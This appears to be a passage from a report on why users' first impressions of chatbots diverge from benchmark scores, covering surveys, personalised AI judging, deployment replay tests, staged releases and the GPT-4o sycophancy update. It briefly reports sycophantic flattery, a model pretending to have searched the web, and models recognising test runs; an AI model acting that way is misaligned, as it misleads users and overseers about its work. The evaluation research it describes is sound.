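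A model can therefore make a better first impression if its errors are harder to notice. If it gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and a user notices half of those errors, it appears to be right 90 per cent of the time. A rival that gets only 12 wrong, all of them obviously, appears to be right 88 per cent of the time, so the user prefers the first model even though it is less accurate.

Length and formatting complicate votes in a similar way. The fact that voters in *RSI Arena* usually chose the longer answer doesn't prove that people like length for its own sake, because a longer answer may contain more useful detail, or better models may simply write more. To separate the effects, a leaderboard can add a style term to the Bradley–Terry model:

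ln(odds that i beats j) = ln r(i) − ln r(j) + γ(L(i) − L(j)).

Here L measures a feature of the answer, such as its length, and γ is how much voters seem to reward that feature. If two models are equally strong but one answer's extra length adds 0.3 to the right-hand side, that answer wins about 57 per cent of the time. The leaderboard estimates γ from all the votes together and then ranks the models by r alone.

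An adjustment like this reduced the experimental Llama 4 model's lead on LMArena. It doesn't separate useful detail from padding, so it may penalise a model for being thorough. It also doesn't correct for short answers that are confident and wrong.

Flattery is harder to adjust for because counting words doesn't measure it. The complaints about GPT-5's colder tone suggest that some users like flattery, but those users may have missed the friendliness instead, since OpenAI changed both at once.

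### When first impressions are too kind

Human projection can also make people trust a model too much. Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 maths problems and let them assign each one to a person or an AI. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and the AI solved 66 per cent, but on the hard problems people solved only 23 per cent and the AI again solved 66. The best strategy was therefore to assign the easy problems to a person and the hard ones to the AI.

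After all 60 problems, many participants still wanted to use the AI for everything. They had seen it do well on hard problems and apparently assumed that it must be good at easy ones. When the researchers gave the AI a name and made its answers appear as if someone were typing them, 34 per cent of participants chose it for all the problems, compared with 15 per cent when they presented it as a "black box". That is about 20 people against 9, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Most chat windows look more like the version with a name and typing.

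Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes an experiment in which people did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. A new user with the same tendency would give a model credit for some wrong answers.

### Bias or good sense?

The best evidence that people overreact to strange errors comes from a study of Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dreyfuss and Raux took real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question, and paired answers that parents had rated as equally useless. In each pair, one mistake was more humanlike than the other. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a bizarre one.

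Participants who saw the bizarre mistakes lost 75 per cent more trust than those who saw the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39 per cent of the group that saw bizarre mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the other group. Only 1.3 per cent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 per cent of the second (about 15) used it, so the evidence about actual use is weak.

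Dreyfuss and Raux regard avoiding the chatbot as a mistake because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. But the participants were not foolish to avoid it. They couldn't have known that most of its answers were useful, because the researchers had selected only failures to show them, much as people on social media see mainly the worst answers.

Users also have good reason to dislike strange errors, even in a model with a high average score. Suppose two models each get 95 of 100 tasks right, so a benchmark gives them the same score. The first model's errors all fall within ten tasks that the user can recognise in advance as risky, while the second could fail on any of the 100. If checking an answer takes three minutes, the user needs half an hour to check the first model's risky answers and five hours to check all of the second's.

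*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues formally that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI's failures need to be easier to detect and understand, as well as rarer.

A blatant mistake shows that the model can fail on tasks that look safe, so the user has to check those too. It is much weaker evidence about how often the model fails or how well it handles hard problems. A user who sees the model miscount the letters in a word has good reason to check its work, but probably not to conclude that it is stupid.

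### From the laboratory to launch day

None of these experiments recreated a launch. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants choose between a formula and a person, while most people at a launch compare a new chatbot with the one they used the day before. Experimenters also chose the tasks, told participants which predictions were wrong, and paid them to stay to the end. Users choose their own prompts, may never learn that an answer was wrong, and can leave after one bad reply.

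Participants also usually formed their opinions alone. On launch day, many people have read others' complaints before they try the model, and they may test the prompt that others are laughing at. An experiment on individuals can show why one person is alarmed when a model miscounts the letters in a word, but not how much of a backlash comes from people copying one another.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found a backlash on Reddit around GPT-5 and a recovery in opinion around GPT-5.1. The recovery resembles the return of trust in some of the experiments, but people may have been responding to real improvements. By then OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users, made GPT-5 warmer and released a new model.

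The share of Reddit posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27 per cent in late 2022 to 46 per cent in late 2025. Anthropic's early reputation on Reddit was worse than OpenAI's, but it recovered. Its negative share fell from 49 per cent in late 2023 to 27 per cent two years later, while its positive share rose from about 20 to 35 per cent.

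## Surveys and collected reviews: what users test and what they value

People on Reddit say whether they like a model, but often not what they asked it or how they judged the answer. To find out, Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers and collected 40 public comparisons of models. They recruited the volunteers on sites such as X and Reddit, and nearly all had a technical background. About half called themselves AI experts, and 92 per cent used AI tools every day.

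### How people test a model

Most of the volunteers (82 per cent) had vibe-tested a model. The most common method was trying tasks from their own work (73 per cent), followed by comparing different models' answers (65 per cent). About 45 per cent gave deliberately vague instructions to see how the model responded. Only 10 per cent had a consistent set of test prompts, and about half improvised. Someone who improvises can't easily tell whether a new model is better or the questions were easier.

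When judging answers, 92 per cent of participants cared about correctness, 59 per cent about clarity, 41 per cent about fit with their workflow and 33 per cent about tone. Before the questions, they had read a definition of vibe-testing that mentioned clarity, workflow and tone but not correctness. This may have prompted some of them to choose those three, so the figure for correctness is the most convincing. Most benchmarks also measure correctness, so they cover part of what these users valued. Participants most often thought benchmarks missed fit with their workflow (61 per cent) and style or personality (41 per cent).

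Itzhak and colleagues also report that 38 of the 44 people who answered the question (86 per cent) had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. But the question covered every model a person had ever used. If each person had tried ten models, and each model had an independent 18 per cent chance of feeling that different from its scores, 86 per cent of people would have come across at least one such model.

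Other answers from the same people suggest that clashes were the exception. When asked to rate how closely their impressions matched published results on a scale from 1 to 7, half chose 5 or 6, fewer than a quarter chose 2 or 3, and nobody chose 1 or 7. Fewer than half were fully aware of the scores of the models they used, so some may have compared their impressions with scores they only partly remembered. Even if someone remembered a clash accurately, we can't tell from their answer whether the score or their impression was right.

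Some users check the scores themselves. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) examines discussions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In about half of 12 discussions about benchmarks, users had difficulty reproducing the reported results, sometimes with the officially recommended settings. The sample is very small, and people who reproduce a score successfully have little reason to post about it.

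Many of the 18 City of Amsterdam staff interviewed for *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) struggled to connect leaderboard scores with their own work. They still said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model. People may therefore choose which model to try by its score without knowing what the score means, and may be surprised when they start using it.

### Forty public comparisons

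Itzhak and colleagues' 40 comparisons came from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news sites. Two language models picked out each place where a reviewer judged a model on a specific task, and the researchers checked the results. In one example, a reviewer asked a model to use cooking to explain an idea to a non-technical audience, and praised the answer as intuitive.

Like this reviewer, users choose what to ask and how to judge the answer. The researchers list seven ways prompts differ, such as how much they leave unsaid, and eleven aspects of judging, such as how tiring an answer is to read. In the formula for the user's verdict V, the choice of prompts sets the shares q, and the choice of criteria affects both the success rates u and the weights w.

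This collection can show what kinds of tests people run but not how common each kind is, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "feels" and "I prefer" and left out reviews without subjective judgments.

### Judging code as a beginner or an expert

Itzhak and colleagues automated these choices to see whether they could change which model wins. They began with a profile of an invented user, a beginner who was an undergraduate, used Python for statistics, and needed clear, well-explained code. The profile described the prompts this person would write and weighted each quality of an answer from 1 to 5.

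A language model then rewrote standard programming problems as that user might ask them. One original problem was to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. In the beginner's version, the user also asked for a recap, some small experiments to try, and an explanation that required only basic Python. In an advanced developer's version, the user asked for only the finished code and a very brief note on the idea and its efficiency.

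Two models answered each prompt, and the researchers ran the code through the benchmark's tests. If only one answer passed, it won. Otherwise, AI judges compared the answers on each quality from the user's point of view, and the weights given to those qualities determined the winner. The judges saw each pair in both orders, in case they favoured whichever answer came first. As a control, the researchers reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

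In one set of contests, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 faced GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won.

| User profile | Original prompts | Control rewrites | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 went from losing almost every contest to winning about three in four. Rewording alone can't explain the change, because the control rewrites made little difference. Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often gave short answers by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. The smaller model therefore served a beginner better until the prompt asked for an explanation, which GPT-5.1 then provided.

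On the original prompts, GPT-5.1's win rate ranged from 1 to 91 per cent across the four profiles, even though the prompts were the same and only the judging differed.

However, both models solved about 94 per cent of the original problems, so their benchmark scores would have been nearly equal and the judges were mostly choosing between two correct programs. The experiment shows that a preference can reverse when the prompt or the judge changes, but it does not show users preferring a model with a clearly lower score.

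The personalised prompts were also unusually detailed, whereas real requests are often short. The beginner's version of the bit problem was about 180 words long, ten times the length of the original. When the researchers instead added one to three words, such as "simple", GPT-5.1 won only 16 per cent of the beginner's contests. A real beginner who types a short request might well prefer the smaller model.

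Personalising the prompts did not always change the winner. Under all three kinds of prompt, the advanced developer preferred GPT-5.1 and the AI researcher did not. The larger of two Alibaba Qwen3 models also won 54 per cent of the beginner's contests under each kind. But the win rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro against the small Gemma 3 4B rose from 48 to 93 per cent.

The reversal also depended partly on the set-up. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were among the judges of the contest between them. Without their votes, GPT-5.1 still rose from 7 to 72 per cent for the beginner, so self-preference doesn't explain that result. But when Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was not a judge, GPT-5.1 rose only from 4 to 40 per cent and still lost.

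### Did people agree with the AI judges?

Six graduate students compared some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. On the original prompts, they agreed with one another 94 per cent of the time and with the AI judges 89 per cent of the time. The researchers had already removed comparisons on which the AI judges agreed too little, which probably raised both figures.

In the only eight comparisons that used personalised prompts, the students agreed with one another 40 per cent of the time and with the AI judges 50 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. The students found the work exhausting, sometimes skimmed long answers, and had to judge on behalf of someone with different needs. Itzhak and colleagues consider this part of the check inconclusive.

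No human judgments support the 77 per cent figure, because the students did not compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B. The AI judges may simply reward answers that follow a long list of requests. Actual beginners might have found some of those answers too long to finish.

### Satisfaction with the leading chatbots

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked people how satisfied they were with the chatbots they already used. They recruited mainly through technology forums and professional networks in late 2025 and received 388 responses. They compared platforms using only the 237 responses from the second of two waves. People gave each chatbot they had used a rating from 1 to 5, and also rated nine possible reasons for choosing it and its performance on six kinds of task.

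Claude averaged 3.80, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek both averaged 3.78. Awan and colleagues call the three statistically indistinguishable. They suggest that once models are good enough, users may care more about the interface, style and price than about small gains on benchmarks.

This may be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Only 45 people rated Claude and 139 rated ChatGPT, so the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.18 points. The survey could easily have missed a real gap of a third of a point. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two of the seven platforms differed significantly, not even Claude and Meta's Llama, which averaged 2.95. Awan and colleagues acknowledge that a five-point scale can compress differences between scores. They also did not compare the ratings with the models' benchmark scores.

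The reasons people gave for choosing a chatbot varied more clearly. ChatGPT's users rated its interface 4.06 out of 5 as a reason for choosing it, and the quality of its answers 3.55. For DeepSeek, the top reason was word of mouth, at 4.02. People can choose a product for one reason and judge its answers by a different standard, so these ratings are compatible with the 92 per cent who told Itzhak and colleagues that they judged answers by correctness.

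When Awan and colleagues asked people what frustrated them most, 22 per cent of 170 responses mentioned invented facts and 15 per cent mentioned refusals or censorship. Only 5 per cent mentioned poor reasoning, which many benchmarks test. People may value good reasoning highly but seldom complain about it because they already get it.

The largest gap in the survey was between two groups of ChatGPT users. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, and those who had started with another tool rated it 2.82. This 1.34-point gap is larger than the one between the best- and worst-rated platforms. Awan and colleagues suggest that people get used to their first chatbot and judge it more kindly. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may also have stopped using it before the survey.

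### People who stopped using a chatbot

The polling company YouGov surveyed current and former users of AI tools in Britain between March and July 2026. It scored satisfaction as the share of satisfied users minus the share of dissatisfied ones. *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* (Sellers, 2026) reports large differences between current and former users.

| Chatbot | Current users | Former users | Both groups |
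|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 77.2 | 14.7 | 35.1 |
| Claude | 74.5 | 21.8 | 56.2 |
| ChatGPT | 66.6 | 2.9 | 46.0 |

DeepSeek ranked first among current users but seventh when YouGov included former users. If the combined score is an average weighted by group size, about two-thirds of the people who rated DeepSeek were former users, compared with about a third for ChatGPT. A survey of current users alone would therefore greatly overstate DeepSeek's popularity among people who had tried it. This is a good reason to doubt that the equal ratings in Awan and colleagues' survey reflect equally good experiences.

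People also choose which tools to try. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* points out that the figures don't show how satisfaction depends on whether a tool is easy to find or has to be sought out. Siri comes with the phone, but someone who seeks out Claude may already expect to like it.

Satisfaction is also different from popularity. According to YouGov (2026), 30.0 per cent of British AI users preferred ChatGPT to other assistants and 4.3 per cent preferred Claude.

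### Larger surveys

The American Customer Satisfaction Index, which rates companies in many industries, surveyed 2,711 US adults for *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026). Gemini scored highest, with 76 out of 100, followed by Microsoft's Copilot with 74, Claude and ChatGPT with 73 each, and Grok and Perplexity with 71 each. Insurance Business' *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* reports American figures from YouGov that instead put Claude ahead of both ChatGPT and Gemini. The order of the leading chatbots therefore depends on how a survey measures satisfaction and whom it includes.

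The survey results also conflict on whether paying users are happier. In the ACSI survey, ChatGPT's subscribers gave it 80, while its users overall gave it 73. Awan and colleagues found no significant difference. Even if subscribers are happier, the paid version may not be the reason, because people who already like a chatbot are more likely to pay for it.

ACSI found that reliability and trust in data security were the strongest drivers of satisfaction. The youngest adults, Generation Z, were the least satisfied, with a score of 69 compared with 74 for each older generation. ACSI attributes this to their using AI for more creative and analytical work, where its performance is still uneven. If so, a model can get lower ratings from people who give it more demanding work, even if it is no worse for them at any given task.

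Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American AI users from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the country's AI users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 per cent relied on different assistants for different tasks. Awan and colleagues found that 82 per cent of their respondents used at least two platforms and inferred that switching was easy. Zou's results complicate that conclusion, because people may try a rival and still return to their usual chatbot out of habit.

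Zou also found that 76 per cent of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41 per cent of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that users come to trust Claude through experience, but acknowledges that people who already trusted it may have been more likely to start using it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they tried Claude.

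## Evaluation designs that could predict the reaction

Questioning the same people before and after they try a model would help explain their opinions, but a developer needs a warning before the release, while it can still make changes. At least seven kinds of test might provide that warning. Researchers have compared some of them with people's votes or ratings, but hardly anyone has compared them with the reaction to a launch.

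### Tests built from real requests

The most direct way to reduce distribution shift is to build a test from real user requests. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) drew its tasks from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with chatbots. The researchers removed requests under ten tokens, conversations over five turns and everything not in English. Three language models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped any that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 tasks in roughly the original mix of subjects, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

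Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay contains the 1,200 words the user asked for. An AI judge works through the checklist, then either scores the answer from 1 to 10 or compares it with another model's answer. If an answer wins only slightly and is much longer, the comparison counts as a tie.

WildBench's comparison scores correlated at 0.98 with Arena's ratings of the top models on hard tasks, and its marks correlated at 0.95. AlpacaEval, an older test, reached 0.89 at best. This is good evidence that WildBench can predict votes, but weaker evidence that it can predict first impressions, because it leaves out the very short and easy requests that many people try first.

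Programming now has some of the most developed tests of this kind. According to Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier*, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built CursorBench after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions. One task is an error report followed by the single word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model will question them.

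Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the median CursorBench prompt at 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public tests. CursorBench also separates models that score similarly elsewhere. In Cursor's own runs, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 scored 68.3 and 65.1 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, but 56.5 and 36.0 per cent on CursorBench. However, Cursor has an interest in the results because it ranks its own models on CursorBench.

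At the start of December 2026, Cursor ranked Gemini 4 Neon first with 65.4 per cent. Some people online were calling the model the best in the world, although it had come sixth on GDPx. Cursor's test, which is built from real sessions, matched those users' opinion better than GDPx, which is built from very hard problems. One model is weak evidence, though. A result for GPT-6.2 Astra would have been a more useful check, but Cursor's table did not include one.

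Other researchers are building similar tests. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from developers' sessions with the AI agent OpenClaw. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) instead reweights existing test items to match people's opinions. The researchers collected 776 ratings from people who had talked to one of seven voice assistants for ten minutes. Ordinary benchmark scores correlated with these ratings at 0.85, and the reweighted items at 0.98. But the weights were fitted to ratings of only seven models, so they may not work as well on others.

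Such tests can be fairly cheap to run. Gan and colleagues spent about 1,520 hours of computing time and $2,400 in fees to test 18 models on some 16,000 items, but found that 50 well-chosen items gave nearly the same scores.

### Replaying old conversations with the new model

A developer with an existing product has a much larger supply of real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. OpenAI takes random conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader measures how often the new model misbehaves in these replies, and OpenAI uses that rate as a forecast. After the release, it runs the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

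The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Its first analysis was of kinds of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The behavior was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues think most of their largest errors arose because the replay did not reproduce ChatGPT's working environment accurately enough.

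Replayed conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. When asked to classify its own past work, GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9 per cent of conventional test runs as tests, but mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. It classified replayed conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour but did not measure whether users liked the replies. OpenAI says the method could in principle predict any property of a model in use. If the company had replayed users' GPT-4o conversations with GPT-5 writing the replies, and measured the replies' warmth and length, it would probably have seen the colder tone that users complained about.

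Outsiders can use the method on public conversations. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Their estimates were useful for ordinary chat, but their errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents. It would therefore have been hard to predict the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra this way, because they mostly concerned long tasks.

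### Blind comparisons with the old model

Most people judge a new chatbot against the one they already use. A developer can imitate this by showing users two unlabeled answers, one from the current model and one from its replacement, and asking which they prefer. Hiding the models' names removes the influence of publicity and of loyalty to the old model.

*CARE* (2026) describes one such design for customer-service agents. Every candidate model first handles the same simulated cases. The system then searches the resulting conversations for bad ones, and finally compares the candidate with the current model on live traffic.

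A new model can clearly win overall and still disappoint many users. Suppose its answer is better than the old model's on 60 per cent of prompts, worse on 30 per cent and equally good on the rest. A user who tries five prompts has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one on which the old model was better (1 − 0.7⁵). The developer therefore needs a list of what got worse as well as an overall win rate.

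Williams and colleagues publish a similar list for misbehaviour. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, six of nine kinds of forbidden content became more common and three became rarer. Hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 cases per 100,000 replies, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9. A list designed to predict users' reactions would also cover tone, length, misunderstood requests and unrequested work.

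The choice of judges can determine which model wins. In one simulated contest, Itzhak and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, the model many users had wanted back. On the original programming problems, GPT-5.1 won 88 per cent of the time when the AI judges took the view of an advanced developer, but only 9 per cent when they took a beginner's. When the prompts reflected each user's needs, it won 82 per cent of the time with the advanced developer and 94 per cent with the beginner. If real users are anything like these judges, a company that recruited only experts to test its model could badly misjudge how beginners would react.

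Comparisons of short answers take fairly little effort to collect. About 400 votes are enough to put a 55 per cent win rate two standard errors above an even split. A list with 20 entries would need about 8,000 votes to measure each entry with the same precision.

OpenAI could have used blind comparisons to detect the problem with GPT-5's tone, but probably not to predict how upset people would be to lose GPT-4o. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would have had to compare whole projects, because users complained about days spent steering the model. For Llama 4, a blind comparison would have helped only if Meta had entered the version it planned to release.

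### Repeated runs

A benchmark score is usually a model's average success rate. Someone who relies on a model every day may care more about whether it succeeds every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ. When p is 90 per cent, the chance that five attempts all succeed is 59 per cent.

That calculation assumes every task is equally hard for the model. If task i has its own success rate p(i), the all-attempts score is the average of p(i)ᵏ over the tasks. A model that averages 90 per cent can have an all-five score anywhere from 59 to 90 per cent. It reaches the upper limit if it always succeeds on nine-tenths of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

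To estimate the score, a tester can run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failures:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If nine of ten runs succeed and k is 5, this is 126/252, or 50 per cent.

Cursor also runs its test several times, but it averages the results to reduce random noise. The average doesn't show how reliable the model is from one run to the next.

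Apparently no one has published a test of whether all-attempts scores, which count a problem as solved only if every attempt succeeds, predict a model's reception better than averages do. All-attempts scores would probably have been useful for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mollick found unstable. They would also have described Galactica better than its score of 98 per cent on school maths, which counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded. Galactica was right on 48 per cent of single attempts, so its chance of solving a problem five times in a row could have been as low as 2.5 per cent. For GPT-5, repeated runs through ChatGPT could have shown how much the answers depended on which model the router chose.

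But running each task five times costs five times as much. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting costs $48.11 per task on CursorBench, so five runs of 100 tasks would cost about $24,000.

### Searching for tail errors

Suppose that a model makes no serious errors in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

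(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, n trials with no failures put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The rule assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

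Williams and colleagues point out that a replay of one million conversations would still probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Adversarial testers, often called red-teamers, find failures more efficiently because they choose prompts likely to cause them. They can show that a failure exists, but not how often users will meet it. For example, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing to 4.1 per cent of the prompts in a difficult set used by OpenAI, up from 1.8 per cent for GPT-5, although such answers became rarer in real use.

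A tester who knows how common the risky prompts are can combine the two approaches. Suppose that 1 per cent of prompts are risky, that the model fails on one in 100 of those, and that it never fails on the others. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, but a tester who runs 300 risky prompts has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. The tester can then multiply the failure rate on risky prompts by 1 per cent to estimate the overall rate. This only works if the tester has correctly identified which prompts are risky.

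The cost of a trial depends on the length of the task. On Artificial Analysis' index, GPT-6.2 Astra costs an average of $4 per trial, and at that rate 30,000 trials would cost $120,000. Trials that need only a short chat reply would cost far less.

This design would probably have helped least with the four launches, because the main complaints were about common problems. For example, anyone who checked a few dozen of Galactica's references would have found false ones.

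### Expert testers and the GPT-4o update

People who spend days with a model can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, but this can prevent a bad launch only if the company listens to them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the next update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

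Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

OpenAI's expert testers also tried the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said that it felt slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so the company had to choose between good test results and a vague warning. It relied on the test results and released the model.

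OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. The new model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities. In the fuller account, it said it would add tests for sycophancy, explain even small updates, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. It also promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch,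 even if the only evidence was testers' opinions and the A/B results looked good.

This seems a sensible reform, but one case can't show how often vague warnings are right. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers object to 80 per cent of bad updates and 30 per cent of good ones. Only about 23 per cent of their objections would then concern a bad update. Cancelling every release that testers objected to would block more than three good updates for each bad one, but delaying those releases for a few days of targeted testing could be well worthwhile.

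The reforms did not prevent users from complaining three months later that GPT-5 was too cold. Preview testers also disliked GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is unclear how much of their criticism OpenAI heard before the launch or whether anyone proposed a delay.

A panel can be small and inexpensive. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), 21 computer scientists were paid $30 to $40 an hour to try a research assistant in 90-minute interviews. For roughly $1,000 in fees, the researchers found nine common kinds of error that their automated tests had missed. But the panel has to resemble the users. A panel of programmers might have warned Meta about Llama 4's code, but would have been less useful for judging Galactica's scientific references.

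### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release the new model to a small share of users, wait, and expand the release only if the results are good. Even a small share provides far more evidence than most tests. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had sent five prompts each, an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers would have appeared about 2,500 times.

Users can also reveal problems the developer did not know to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model can find unknown kinds of misbehaviour by reading how people respond to an AI model's replies.

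The GPT-4o update shows two ways a staged release can fail. The A/B test was a small first stage, but it measured whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. OpenAI then completed the rollout within two days and spent the next two monitoring it, when everyone already had the new model. A staged release limits the damage only if the developer waits long enough between stages to learn from each one.

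A slower release of GPT-5 would have let people keep GPT-4o while OpenAI collected complaints. It might also have exposed the router fault while few people depended on the router, unless the fault appeared only under the load of a full launch. Meta could have let a few developers test the Llama 4 models first, but it could not take back files that people had already downloaded.

The main drawback of a staged release is the delay, since a rival may release its own model first. The early users will also post their opinions, so the public can form its first impression from the first stage.

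### Simulated users and AI judges

Replacing the people with language models would be much cheaper. One model can simulate the user and another can judge the answers, so a developer can test thousands of conversations overnight.

Balepur and colleagues first tested their research assistant this way, and it did well. It then satisfied the 21 real users 73 per cent of the time. Their complaints were often about things a judge could easily overlook, such as a description that overstated the user's expertise or a suggested search that was too narrow.

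The researchers then checked whether four AI judges could have predicted the complaints. They gave each judge the same context the users had seen, a definition of each type of complaint and six examples. For every output that a user had disliked, the test contained two that the same user had liked, so a judge that always guessed "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that.

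This is a serious warning, but it comes from one product and a small group of computer scientists. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or specially trained judges might do better. AI judges are fairly good at predicting which answer most people will prefer, but judging whether an answer suits a particular person is harder.

*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) suggests one reason for the poor results. It found that, for AI-written summaries in a search engine, methods using only the question and the summary predicted satisfaction less well than one that also used people's behaviour. A developer can observe that behaviour only once some people are using the product, so a judge that relies on it would be most useful during a staged release.

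Simulated users may be better at comparing versions of a narrow product. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared simulated and real results for four versions of a customer-service agent. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation was 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions.

The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 22.4 per cent of simulated conversations, compared with 89.0 per cent of real ones. A simulator like this would give a new model much more information than most real users do, so it could miss the problems that come from short, vague requests.

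### The designs and the four launches

The table roughly shows how each design might have helped. Entries marked † are inferences, because nobody tried that design on that launch or published the result. The other entries describe something people measured or reported, sometimes only after the release.

| Design | Galactica | Llama 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests | Requests for articles would reveal false references† | Would reveal weak coding† | Would reveal the colder tone, if graded† | Would help if the tasks were long† |
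| Blind comparison with the old model | No direct predecessor in public use | Blind votes put the released Maverick 32nd | Would reveal the tone, but not the attachment to GPT-4o† | Would need whole projects† |
| Repeated runs | 48% on one attempt, 98% at least once in 100 | Little help† | Would reveal uneven answers from the router† | Would reveal instability† |
| Search for tail errors | Unnecessary, since errors were common† | Little help† | Little help† | Little help† |
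| Panel that can delay release | Scientists would find false references† | Developers would find weak coding† | Could warn about tone, but not a launch-day fault† | Preview testers disliked it; a delay might have helped† |
| Staged release | Would limit the outcry† | Would help only before the public download† | Would let people keep GPT-4o for longer† | Would allow fixes before the full launch† |
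| Simulated users and AI judges | Little help without fact-checking† | Could catch failing code† | Would probably miss the attachment to GPT-4o† | Would probably miss the effort of steering† |

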